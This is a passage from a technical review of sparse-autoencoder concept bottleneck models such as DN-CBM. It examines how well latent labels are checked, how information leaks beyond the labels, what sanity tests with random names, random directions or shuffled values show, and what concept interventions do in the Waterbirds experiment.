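One also cannot infer a narrow latent's label from a broader latent's label. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines pairs of latents in which one fires only on tokens where the other also fires, and tests whether the narrower concept is a kind of the broader one. When the broader latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of the pairs passed the test. The paper also describes two latents in which a language model found nothing in common, although the tokens on which both fired formed a clear concept. A linear head can detect such a concept by weighting the two latents so that the decision changes only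 when both fire. The explanation would then list two labels, neither of which names the concept.

### How Rao and colleagues checked their labels

For their user study, Rao and colleagues sorted the 8,192 latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's dictionary vector and its label. They drew five latents at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000, and added nine of CLIP's own neurons for comparison. Participants saw each label with twelve pictures, the four that activated the latent most strongly in each of three image collections. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether the pictures shared a recognizable concept and whether the label described it.

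The 22 responses favoured the SAE latents over the neurons on both questions. Latents whose labels were closer to their dictionary vectors also had more consistent pictures. The low ratings in the bottom group suggest that some latents there have no recognizable concept, so a better label wouldn't help them. That group makes up about a quarter of the dictionary, and the head can use those latents like any others.

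Fifteen latents are a small sample, and the study covered only the pictures with the strongest activations. It therefore gives some evidence about precision at high activations but none about recall, because a latent labeled "bird" would have passed even if it did not activate on penguins.

Rao and colleagues ran a second check on SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs that people have annotated with 102 attributes. They named latents after these attributes, dropped latents whose dictionary vector was far from every attribute, and merged those with the same name. They chose an activation threshold for each attribute on held-out data. For each picture, they then divided the number of attributes present in both the annotations and the latents' labels by the number present in at least one of them, a measure called the Jaccard index. The average was 18.3%. Comparing the picture with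 the attribute's name directly in CLIP, without an SAE, gave 22.0%, and an earlier method gave 15.7% in a similar setup.

CLIP alone reaches only 22.0%, so much of the disagreement must come from CLIP or from the annotations, and the SAE makes it somewhat worse. But the test conditions were also more favorable to the labels than ordinary use of DN-CBM, where the words come from a general list, duplicates stay separate, and even badly aligned latents keep their labels.

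The label a latent receives depends on which words are in the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the two latents labelled "bridges" took those names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", apparently because each city has a well-known bridge of the right type. The labels of the two "tree" latents likewise changed to "christmas tree" and "tree in field", or to "ornaments" and "branches". These changes don't affect the latents or the head, so the classifier makes the same decisions with the same accuracy, even though a decision may be attributed to "arch bridge" with one vocabulary and "prague" with another.

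### Comparing latents with human annotations

A label may be wrong because the naming method chose badly or because the latent has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without using labels. People see a set of examples and try to pick out the one that doesn't activate the latent, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For 56 latents of language-model SAEs, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the other examples came from the strongest tenth of activations. For most latents, the activating examples thus have something in common that people can recognize, but not clearly enough for any label to predict the latent's activations well.

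Other studies start from a human concept and look for a latent that matches it. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses 1,000 clinical trials with annotations for 167 attributes of their eligibility criteria. For each attribute, it selects the best single latent on half of the trials and scores it on the other half. The average F1 was 0.399. Only 58 attributes had a latent that scored above 0.5, and 28 had one above 0.7. These results measure how many human concepts have a latent of their own, not how many latents have a correct label. But a method that can only name latents after human concepts will have trouble with a dictionary that isolates so few of them.

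*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, compared image latents with bird and COCO annotations and also tested whether a matched latent responds to the attribute itself. A latent can match "striped belly" across thousands of photographs because it responds to something else that striped birds have in common. They therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. The matched latents should switch on when the edit adds the attribute and off when it removes it. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test.

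Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. On birds, one common type of SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but its response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four SAE types tested also responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, while their matches stayed as good or improved. Having more latents makes coincidental matches more likely. DN-CBM's 8,192 latents are beyond the tested range, but its SAE learned from a much larger and more varied set of images, so the same decline may not occur.

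A label can also be accurate on the data used to write it and wrong elsewhere. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps labels based on chat conversations and tests them on web text, biology abstracts and a newer model's answers. A language model judges which documents have the labelled property. Latents from a larger backbone did better than those from a smaller one on data similar to the SAE's training data, but about the same on other data. DN-CBM's design carries this risk because it uses one set of labels for every task.

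### What the labelled latents leave out

Even if each label is well supported, the labelled latents may account for little of what the head receives. In Munigety's experiment with GPT-2 small, the fifteen name latents explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, and the most selective of them explained 3.4%. Keeping only the strongest latent on each prompt explained 25%, and keeping the twenty strongest explained 95%. Much of an activation can therefore lie outside the latents that look easiest to name, although variance isn't the same as information about a class.

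The name latents also failed on new names. Munigety tried eight that were missing from the SAE's training prompts, and none of the ten most selective latents was the main latent for any of them. The eight names fell into three groups that no ordinary word describes, each with its own main latent: Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate; Lucy and Emma; and Peter and Paul. The SAE had only 1,024 latents and 2,000 training prompts, so a larger one might separate the names better.

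Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a set of active latents behaves like a list of true labels. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate new latents and leave the "shovel" latents on. They put nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives, one at a time, for 200 sequences. If S₀ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and S_k the set active on the same noun after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

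|S₀ \ S_k| / |S₀|

where the numerator counts the latents in S₀ that are missing from S_k. The share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives.

Absorption could explain this if a latent for "yellow shovel" became active in place of the one for "shovel". But the losses followed similar trends in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, so Bolik and colleagues think absorption accounts for only part of them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had often already used the information. Automatic labels described the lost latents slightly less well than those that stayed active.

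A label that describes shovels in general is still true of a yellow shovel. If the latent with that label switches off when the shovel is yellow, its activations contain information about the adjective that the label does not. A classifier could use this information to recognize yellow shovels without any latent labelled "yellow", although Bolik and colleagues didn't train such a classifier. These losses are unavoidable in SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, because each newly active latent displaces another. DN-CBM's SAE has no fixed number, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with images.

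### Replacing each latent with its label

The most direct test of whether labels explain a classifier is to replace the latents with their labels. A person or a model judges whether each label is true of each input. Researchers then train a second head on these yes-or-no judgements and compare it with the head trained on the latents. If the labels capture all the information about the class that the original head gets from the latents, the two heads should perform equally well.

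Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) carried out this comparison on text in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They used SAE latents to generate hypotheses about what makes people click on a headline or give a restaurant a low rating. They trained an SAE on text embeddings (lists of 1,536 numbers, each list representing one text), selected the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome, and had GPT-4o label each latent from ten texts that activated it strongly and ten that activated it weakly. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each label was true of each new text.

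They also proved a limit on how much predictive power a latent can lose when its label replaces it. Let Z be 1 when the latent fires and Ẑ be 1 when the label is true, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation S(Z) is the absolute difference between the average outcome when Z is 1 and when it is 0, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the label. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

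Suppose precision and recall are both 0.8, and the latent fires on 5% of texts. The right side is then 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If the average outcome differs by 0.5 between texts where the latent fires and texts where it doesn't, it must differ by at least 0.29 between texts where the label is true and texts where it's false. So when a label is accurate, whether its latent fires can leak only a little information beyond the label. But the limit doesn't cover how strongly the latent fires, and it applies to one latent at a time, so small gaps across thousands of latents could still add up.

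For star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews, replacing the 20 latents with their labels lowered R², the share of variance explained, by 0.06, to 0.76. For the party of speakers in the US Congress, the same replacement caused no loss, and the only loss came from reducing the 4,096 latents to 20. For pairs of headlines, the largest loss came from replacing the embeddings with SAE latents, which lowered the AUC by 0.08.

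The loss in predictive power from the replacement depends heavily on the quality of the labels. Movva and colleagues wrote ten candidate labels for each of the 20 Yelp latents and compared the best and worst sets. The judgements explained 0.76 of the variance in ratings with the best labels and only 0.61 with the worst. One latent's better label, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 0.10 on its own, while its worse label, about restaurants trying to respond to a complaint, explained 0.003. Both sets described the same latents, so about 0.15 of any gap measured with the worst labels would disappear with the best ones.

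These results are encouraging, but the conditions were more favourable than in DN-CBM. Each SAE was trained on the same kind of text as the task, the head used only 20 latents, and each label was the best of three candidates. The other 4,076 latents in the Congress SAE had no labels, so the test can't show whether the accuracy they added came from nameable concepts. Movva and colleagues also used the latents only to find hypotheses and then tested the labels directly, whereas a classifier with an SAE bottleneck still uses the latents to make predictions. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, though they may be less effective for acting on known ones.

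### Annotator error and other causes of a gap

Annotator errors can create a gap between the two heads even when the labels are correct. Suppose a label is true of 80% of the inputs in one class and 20% in the other, and its latent fires exactly when the label is true. If the classes are equally common, a head on the latent is right 80% of the time. If an annotator gets a random 10% of the judgements wrong, a head on those judgements is right only 74% of the time. The annotator's errors account for the entire six-point gap, which could be mistaken for leakage.

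Movva and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the loss on Yelp. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer "no" when uncertain, which makes it more likely to miss labels that are true. Having people judge a sample of the same texts would show how often the model errs and how much of the loss those errors could explain.

They also point out that a yes-or-no judgement can't capture how strongly a latent fires. Training a third head on the binarized latents would separate the effect of losing that information from the effects of wrong labels and annotator error.

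Errors can also hide leakage. An annotator who judges "mentions plans to return to the restaurant" partly by the overall tone of a review puts information about the rating into the judgement. A label may also predict the outcome better than its latent does, especially if it nearly restates the outcome, as "disappointed with the meal" would for a star rating. Either effect could make up for information that the latent has and the label lacks, so the absence of a loss on Congress doesn't rule out leakage. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by training a head on the judgements and latents together and measuring how much it improves on a head trained on the judgements alone.

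As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on DN-CBM, although M-CBM trains its concept scores on annotations from the start. The skin-lesion task has seven classes, so a sparse head with an NEC of 5 would use at most 35 labels, few enough for dermatologists to judge on several hundred pictures. If the labels included "magnesium" and "ted", the two behind the correct melanoma prediction, the dermatologists would presumably answer "no" to both for every picture, and a head trained on their answers would get no information from those two labels.

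## Tests that randomize names, directions or values

Asking dermatologists whether a lesion shows "magnesium" takes expert time, and annotators' errors can hide leakage or look like it. Many researchers instead replace one part of a classifier, such as a concept's name, direction or value, with something random and measure how much accuracy remains. If the classifier does as well with the random part as with the real one, its accuracy is no evidence for the real one. The implications for leakage depend on what information the randomization removes and what it keeps.

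### Random names

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built bird classifiers on phrases suggested by the language model GPT-3. Each classifier scores a phrase by how well CLIP's vector for the phrase matches its vector for the picture. For comparison, the researchers made phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random ones gave the same accuracy as GPT-3's, but with 64 they did much worse. As the list got shorter, phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings" began to beat the fully random ones, so meaning seems to matter mainly when the list is short.

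De Santis and colleagues ran a similar test on the bird photographs in 2026, with models that learn their concept scores from automatic annotations. They replaced every concept with a phrase such as "bird pizza", made of "bird" and a random dictionary word of three to eight letters. They included "bird" so that the annotator would answer "yes" for at least some pictures. An object detector (for VLG-CBM) or a multimodal language model (for M-CBM) then labeled pictures as containing these made-up concepts, and the models learned from those labels.

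Even with these phrases, the original VLG-CBM, which annotates each concept only on pictures of its own classes, came close to the unrestricted network's 76.7% accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector annotate every concept on every picture, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better at low NCC. For M-CBM, real concepts beat random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the gap disappeared at an NCC of about 10 and above.

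M-CBM's advantage at low NCC may come partly from reference pictures rather than the names. With real names, the annotator also sees 25 pictures that strongly activate the latent behind the concept. De Santis and colleagues left these out for random names to avoid revealing the original concept. In a separate test on real bird attributes, such pictures raised the annotator's accuracy from 65.9% to 69.5%. A fairer comparison would leave the pictures out for real names too.

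The models with random names also stayed far above chance, which De Santis and colleagues take as a sign that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage. The annotator's answers about bird pizza are probably not random. If they follow some colour or shape, similar birds get similar answers, and the answers carry information about the species. The number of concepts also matters because, according to De Santis and colleagues, a dense linear head can recover the backbone's activation once there are about half as many concepts as numbers in the activation. Their bird model is in that range, with 278 concepts and 512 numbers in the activation.

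In all these models, the names are chosen before training, and different names lead to different concept scores. In DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues' SAE bottleneck, the names are assigned after training and never enter a class's score. Replacing the names of all 8,192 latents with random words would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, however accurate the real names were. The random-word test is informative only for models whose names affect training, and a tie between random and real names in a trained SAE bottleneck is no evidence of leakage.

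Random names can still test an SAE bottleneck if another part of the test depends on the names. In the label-replacement test that Movva and colleagues ran, an annotator judges whether each label is true and a second head learns from the judgements. Shuffling the labels among the latents would test the names if each latent kept its weight from the original head. A newly trained second head would receive the same judgements in a different order and reach the same accuracy. Suppose the original head gives a latent labelled "stripes" a weight of 3 for the class "zebra" and one labelled "fins" a weight of −3. Only "stripes" is true of a zebra, so a zebra scores 3 with the right labels and −3 with the labels swapped. If shuffling the labels hardly lowered accuracy, the original head's weights would have little to do with the names.

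### Random directions

Random phrases can work as well as chosen ones because each phrase supplies a direction in activation space, and enough random directions preserve the activation. Let δ be the difference between two activations, and let p be a random direction with independent standard normal entries. The square of p · δ then equals ‖δ‖² on average. A single direction gives a poor estimate, but the average over K directions is typically within a fraction √(2/K) of ‖δ‖², or 10% for 200 directions. The distances between pictures are therefore roughly preserved.

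The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. To preserve all the distances among N points to within a chosen error, it is enough to use a number of random directions that grows with the logarithm of N, however many numbers each activation has. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that a later version of the lemma covers every activation a backbone can produce, not just a finite sample. It assumes that the activations lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, far fewer than the n numbers in an activation. The required number of directions is then of the order of

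m · log(n V R / (τ ε)) · log(1/q) / ε²

where ε is the tolerated error in the distances and q the chance of failure. V is the surface's volume, R describes how regularly points can cover it, and 1/τ bounds how sharply it curves. The number grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of n.

For a flat surface, they write down the head that undoes the projection. Suppose every activation is a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1. The random concept scores are c = Pa, for a random matrix P with at least m rows. With probability 1, one can solve for z and get back

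a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves such a system. If a linear classifier W works on the activations, the head WU(PU)⁺ makes exactly the same predictions from the random scores. Srivastava and colleagues had shown that the expected error vanishes as the number of random concepts approaches n. Here m concepts suffice, and the recovery is exact for every input.

For example, suppose the activations vary along only two directions, by amounts z₁ and z₂, and two random concepts have the scores c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. If a linear probe scores some class as 3z₁ + 6z₂, a head on the concepts can get the same score by computing 3c₁ − 3c₂, whatever the concepts are named.

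Real activations fit these assumptions only roughly, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also ran experiments with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, with a CLIP backbone, they trained only the head on a fixed set of random directions, then repeated this with larger sets. As the number of directions grew, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the activations with less error. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts, taken from an annotated image collection, a knowledge graph or a GPT model, did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. The pattern was the same on a bird dataset and two others.

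These heads had a sparsity penalty but no fixed limit on the number of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues had found that random concepts lose accuracy quickly under such a limit. The tie with random directions therefore shows that accuracy without a limit on concepts is uninformative. A model limited to five concepts per class might or might not tie with random directions.

### A head that follows the names

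Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested concept scores with an oracle head, which isn't trained on the scores but applies the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts. It can't learn to use anything else in the scores, so it fails if the scores don't match their names. The researchers compared it with an ordinary trained head on Elements, a collection of artificial pictures in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The task is to sort single objects into 36 classes. The table shows the results for different ways of training the scores.

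| Training of the concept scores | Concepts right | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
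| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from an object detector (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish good concept scores from bad ones. The oracle head's accuracy drops to 21% with scores learned from abstract patterns and to 4% with VLG-CBM, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Concept accuracy is also a poor guide, since VLG-CBM gets 85% of the concepts right. The detector rarely found the concepts in these artificial pictures, and scores that almost never indicate a concept are usually right when most pictures don't contain it. The opposite happens in the second row, possibly because scores that are too high or too low overall can still rank the right concept first, which would be enough for the oracle head.

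Comparing directions can also mislead. In the model trained on noisy labels, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with the true ones, yet the scores were right 98% of the time. This is possibly because the activations occupy only part of the space, so any component of a direction outside that part changes the cosine but not the scores. The same caution applies to DN-CBM's labels, which come from the directions of dictionary vectors.

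Random noise in the labels did little harm because it mostly averages out during training, but systematic errors remain. If an annotator reports a boat whenever there is water, the model learns a direction for water under the label "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how strongly each annotator's errors correlate with the backbone's activations and suggest ranking annotators by this correlation. On Elements, it was lowest for VLG-CBM's object detector, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the detector's labels gave by far the worst result with the oracle head, so the correlation alone is a bad criterion.

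Their estimate of the damage from unsuitable training pictures looks more useful. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the pictures used for learning concepts from the task's pictures. If it misclassifies a fraction e of them, the estimated difference between the two sets is 2(1 − 2e), which is zero when the classifier can only guess. On Elements, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy on the new pictures, and it requires no annotations of the task's pictures. It could be used to compare DN-CBM's captioned web pictures with photographs of birds or skin lesions, though nobody has shown that it predicts errors in the labels of SAE latents.

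A large gap between the two heads shows that the trained head uses the scores in a way that the names don't explain, but the absence of a gap doesn't rule out leakage. In the first row of the table, every concept is right and both heads are perfect, yet a leakage score from earlier work was 0.56 for the trained head, higher than the 0.41 for abstract patterns.

All these bottlenecks use linear directions. Repeating the test on an SAE bottleneck would require a task with a known rule that maps concepts to classes, and latents named after those concepts. Elements has such a rule. One could train an SAE on its backbone, name the latents, and apply the rule to those named after shapes, colours and textures.

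### Random sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized either the dictionary vectors or the encoder weights of SAEs for language models. In one version, they froze the dictionary vectors at their random starting values and trained the encoder as usual. In another, they froze the encoder weights at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In a third, they trained the dictionary vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

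They then evaluated these SAEs on common tests. One measures how well the best one or five latents predict a property of a text, such as its language, topic or sentiment. Another measures whether copying latent values from one word to another changes only the intended fact. For example, when values are copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table gives average scores for one type of SAE on the small model Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs have 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time.

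| SAE | Variance explained | Best latent | Best five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary vectors near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary vectors random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A language model also described latents and then predicted from the descriptions which texts activate them. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose dictionary vectors stayed near their random initial values. With random encoder weights, the predictions were still more than 70% accurate for about 30% of the latents, compared with 50% for guessing.

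The paper's claim that the random versions match the trained SAEs is a little too strong. Across layers, models and SAE types, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 for the best single latent and 20 of 30 for editing. For the SAE in the table, the gap to the best random version also grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which is about the number a sparse bottleneck typically uses per class. Still, the random versions show how high a score can be without much learning.

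The version that stays near its random start still has room to learn a good deal about real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its vectors have practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature direction. But a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fully freezing the encoder or the decoder gives a cleaner baseline.

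The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the latents can fire in consistent contexts even though their dictionary vectors are arbitrary. This would be especially harmful for DN-CBM, because its naming method would give each latent the word closest to an arbitrary vector, while the head could still classify well from the latents' activations.

An SAE can miss features even when it reconstructs activations well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active in each, and gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Rao and colleagues chose DN-CBM's SAE by how well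 CLIP could classify from the reconstructions, and that criterion may not detect missing features either.

These experiments did not include a concept bottleneck. Adding one would mean training the same sparse head on a normal SAE and on one with random encoder weights, using the same backbone. If both reached the same accuracy at an NCC of 5, that accuracy would not be evidence that training had found useful concepts. If the random SAE were much less accurate, the trained latents would be providing something that random ones can't, but their labels could still be wrong. Klotz and colleagues' test with edited pictures checks the labels more directly.

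### Shuffled values

In a finished SAE bottleneck, one can randomize only the latents' values and leave the names, the SAE and the head unchanged. Two ways of shuffling these values would help locate leakage.

One test, mentioned earlier as an alternative to binarization, shuffles each latent's magnitudes among the inputs on which it fires. This keeps the firing pattern but removes any link between magnitude and class among those inputs. Suppose a latent labelled "striped" fires at 0.9 and 0.8 on two zebras, at 0.5 and 0.4 on two tigers, and not at all on two lions. The head has a weight of 10 on this latent and a bias of −6.5, and classifies a picture as a zebra if the score is positive, which gets all six pictures right. After the shuffle, each zebra and tiger has an even chance of being classified correctly, while the lions are still classified correctly, so accuracy falls from 100% to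 67% on average. If the latent fired only on the two zebras, at 0.9 and 0.8, and the bias were −4, the shuffle would not change any classifications.

This shuffle can exaggerate the role of magnitudes because it breaks the relations between latents. Suppose two latents fire at 0.2 and 0.8 on one picture and at 0.7 and 0.3 on another, so they always add up to 1. After separate shuffles, they may add up to 0.5 or 1.5, and a head that depends on their sum will make mistakes even if neither magnitude is related to the class. Replacing each value with the latent's average, 0.45 and 0.55, keeps the sum at 1. If accuracy falls with the shuffle but not with the averages, added noise probably caused the drop, rather than lost information.

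The other way is to shuffle a latent's values among pictures with the same annotated label, so that values from pictures where the label is true stay among those pictures, and likewise where it is false. This preserves the relationship between the label and the latent's value but removes any other information the values carry about each picture, including information in the firing pattern.

Suppose a latent labelled "dog" fires at 1 on two terriers but not on two poodles or four cats. A head that answers "terrier" when the latent fires gets all eight pictures right. Shuffling the magnitudes has no effect, since both are 1. Shuffling within the label distributes two ones and two zeros at random among the four dogs, so the head gets an average of two dogs right, plus the four cats. Accuracy falls to 75% on average, the best possible from knowing only which animals are dogs. If the task were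 to tell dogs from cats, the latent would miss the two poodles before the shuffle and two random dogs after it. Accuracy would be 75% both times, so a latent's failure to fire on some dogs doesn't by itself register as leakage.

Shuffling one latent at a time misses information that is spread thinly across many latents. In the earlier example of 1,900 latents that each fire slightly more often in one class, shuffling any one of them would barely change the accuracy, so all of them have to be shuffled in the same run. Exchanging all the latents' values together between pictures with identical labels avoids impossible combinations. Each picture then receives the prediction of another picture that a reader couldn't tell from it by the labels. This works for the five labels in a typical explanation, which allow at most 32 combinations. With 20 labels there are about a million combinations, and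 few pictures would have a partner.

To check that a drop isn't due to chance, one can repeat the shuffle 999 times, count the runs whose accuracy is at least as high as the original, add one and divide by 1,000. If the result is small, the head almost certainly uses something that the shuffle destroys. Whether that is leakage depends on the label and the annotations. For example, magnitudes may reflect how striped an animal is. And if an annotator misses some dogs, shuffling within the label mixes those dogs' values with the cats' values, which makes an accurate latent look leaky.

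As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run either shuffle on an SAE bottleneck, so both are proposals. Shuffling magnitudes would need only a trained head and stored activations. Shuffling within labels would also need annotations, but only for the latents that the head uses.

In the closest published work, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M and made a copy of each with synthetic values. The copies are correlated with one another as the originals are, but add no information about the class beyond what the originals contain. Enkhbayar then trained a single linear classifier on the originals and copies together to tell positive from negative film reviews. An original that gets a much larger weight than its copy probably contributes information of its own. The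 method selected 129 of the 512 latents, at a threshold meant to keep false selections to about 10%.

The test doesn't use labels or separate whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires, so a selected latent may or may not leak. Real latents are often zero and never negative, but the copies come from a normal distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero and can be negative. The 10% guarantee may therefore not hold. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, but some of these may duplicate others, since a latent can get a small weight when its information is also available elsewhere.

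In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) randomized which latents they removed. On one text task, removing nine selected latents lowered a language model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random latents that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 draws. Without that matching, removing random latents might have had less effect only because they rarely fired. Matching would also help when testing an explanation of a classifier's decision, because the latents ranked highest in the explanation tend to be the strongest ones.

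## What happens when a concept is changed by hand, and whether leakage is always harmful

Hoang and colleagues intervened on latents by removing them to see what changed. A user who wants to correct a concept in an SAE bottleneck must also change activations. She can set a latent to zero, set it to a value typical when its concept is present, or keep a chosen group of latents and set all the others to zero.

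The head is linear, so the effect on the scores is easy to calculate. Changing latent j from h_j to v changes the score of class k by

w_kj (v − h_j)

It is much harder to know whether the change corresponds to the concept in the latent's label.

### Edits that change too much or too little

The earlier latent labelled "striped" also responds to open grassland. It fires at 0.9 on a zebra on grassland and at 0.4 on a zebra in a forest. If the head gives it a weight of 10 for "zebra", setting the latent to zero lowers the first image's zebra score by 9 and the second's by 4, although both animals have the same stripes. A user who tries to measure how much the stripes mattered this way gets an answer that also depends on the grass. Almudévar and colleagues object to interventions on ordinary CBMs for the same reason, because changing a concept's score also changes whatever else the score encodes.

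An edit can also leave much of the concept in place. DN-CBM has two latents labelled "bridges", and setting one to zero leaves the other unchanged. Latents with different labels may carry the concept too, as in Munigety's experiment, where GPT-2 small still got nearly every name right without its name latents.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes this as one of two ways that deleting unwanted concepts can fail. The other is that the model may have relied on those concepts so heavily that it performs badly without them. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that the model has to be retrained after the concepts are deleted.

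### What value means "present"

Zero is a fairly natural value for an absent concept, although absorption can keep a latent at zero when its concept is present. No value is as obvious for a present concept. If a CBM's scores are probabilities, a user can enter 1. If they are logits, a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to predicted probabilities and converts the result back to a logit. Espinosa Zarlenga sets unbounded scores to +5 for "present" and −5 for "absent".

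Neither rule suits SAE latents. If a latent fires on 1% of images, its 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero, so "present" and "absent" would be the same value. A latent can't be −5, and +5 may be far above its maximum or well within its normal range.

In the earlier classifier, which separates zebras from tigers by how strongly "striped" fires (0.9 for zebras, 0.4 for tigers), no single value for a confirmed "striped" works for both animals, because the head relies on a difference in strength that the label doesn't express. Setting the latent to its average over the images on which it fires gives a score of exactly zero, so a user who correctly confirms that a zebra is striped would turn a right answer into a tie. If the value is set to 0.9, confirming that a tiger is striped would make the classifier call it a zebra.

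Almudévar and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of an intervention requires the distribution of the score given the concept, and that a CBM doesn't define that distribution if the score contains other information. In their experiments, correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error. Two variants whose heads received only yes-or-no values responded better to corrections.

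### The Waterbirds experiment

Rao and colleagues tested interventions on DN-CBM with Waterbirds-100, a set of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. The test pictures also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the background doesn't predict the type of bird in the test set.

Rao and colleagues trained a head with a strong sparsity penalty on the SAE for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, then kept only the five largest weights for each class. For "landbird", the latents were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". For "waterbird", they were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers classified the first three landbird latents and the first two waterbird latents by hand as bird concepts. They then measured accuracy with only the bird concepts and with only the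 others.

| Test pictures | All ten concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy by 15.3 and 13.8 percentage points on the two combinations missing from training, and lowered it by less than two points on the others. The intervention therefore worked for a user who wants the classifier to rely more on the bird.

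It worked less well at isolating what the labels describe. With only bird concepts left, the classifier still recognized landbirds 10.2 points more often on land than on water, down from 27.3 with all ten concepts, and waterbirds 20.1 points more often on water than on land, down from 35.8. Removing every latent with a background label therefore left over a third of the first gap and over half of the second. Either latents such as "gull" respond partly to the sea, or they respond less to a gull in an unfamiliar place. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations learned by CLIP are likely to persist in the concepts. This classifier used only ten latents, so the effect doesn't require thousands of faint ones.

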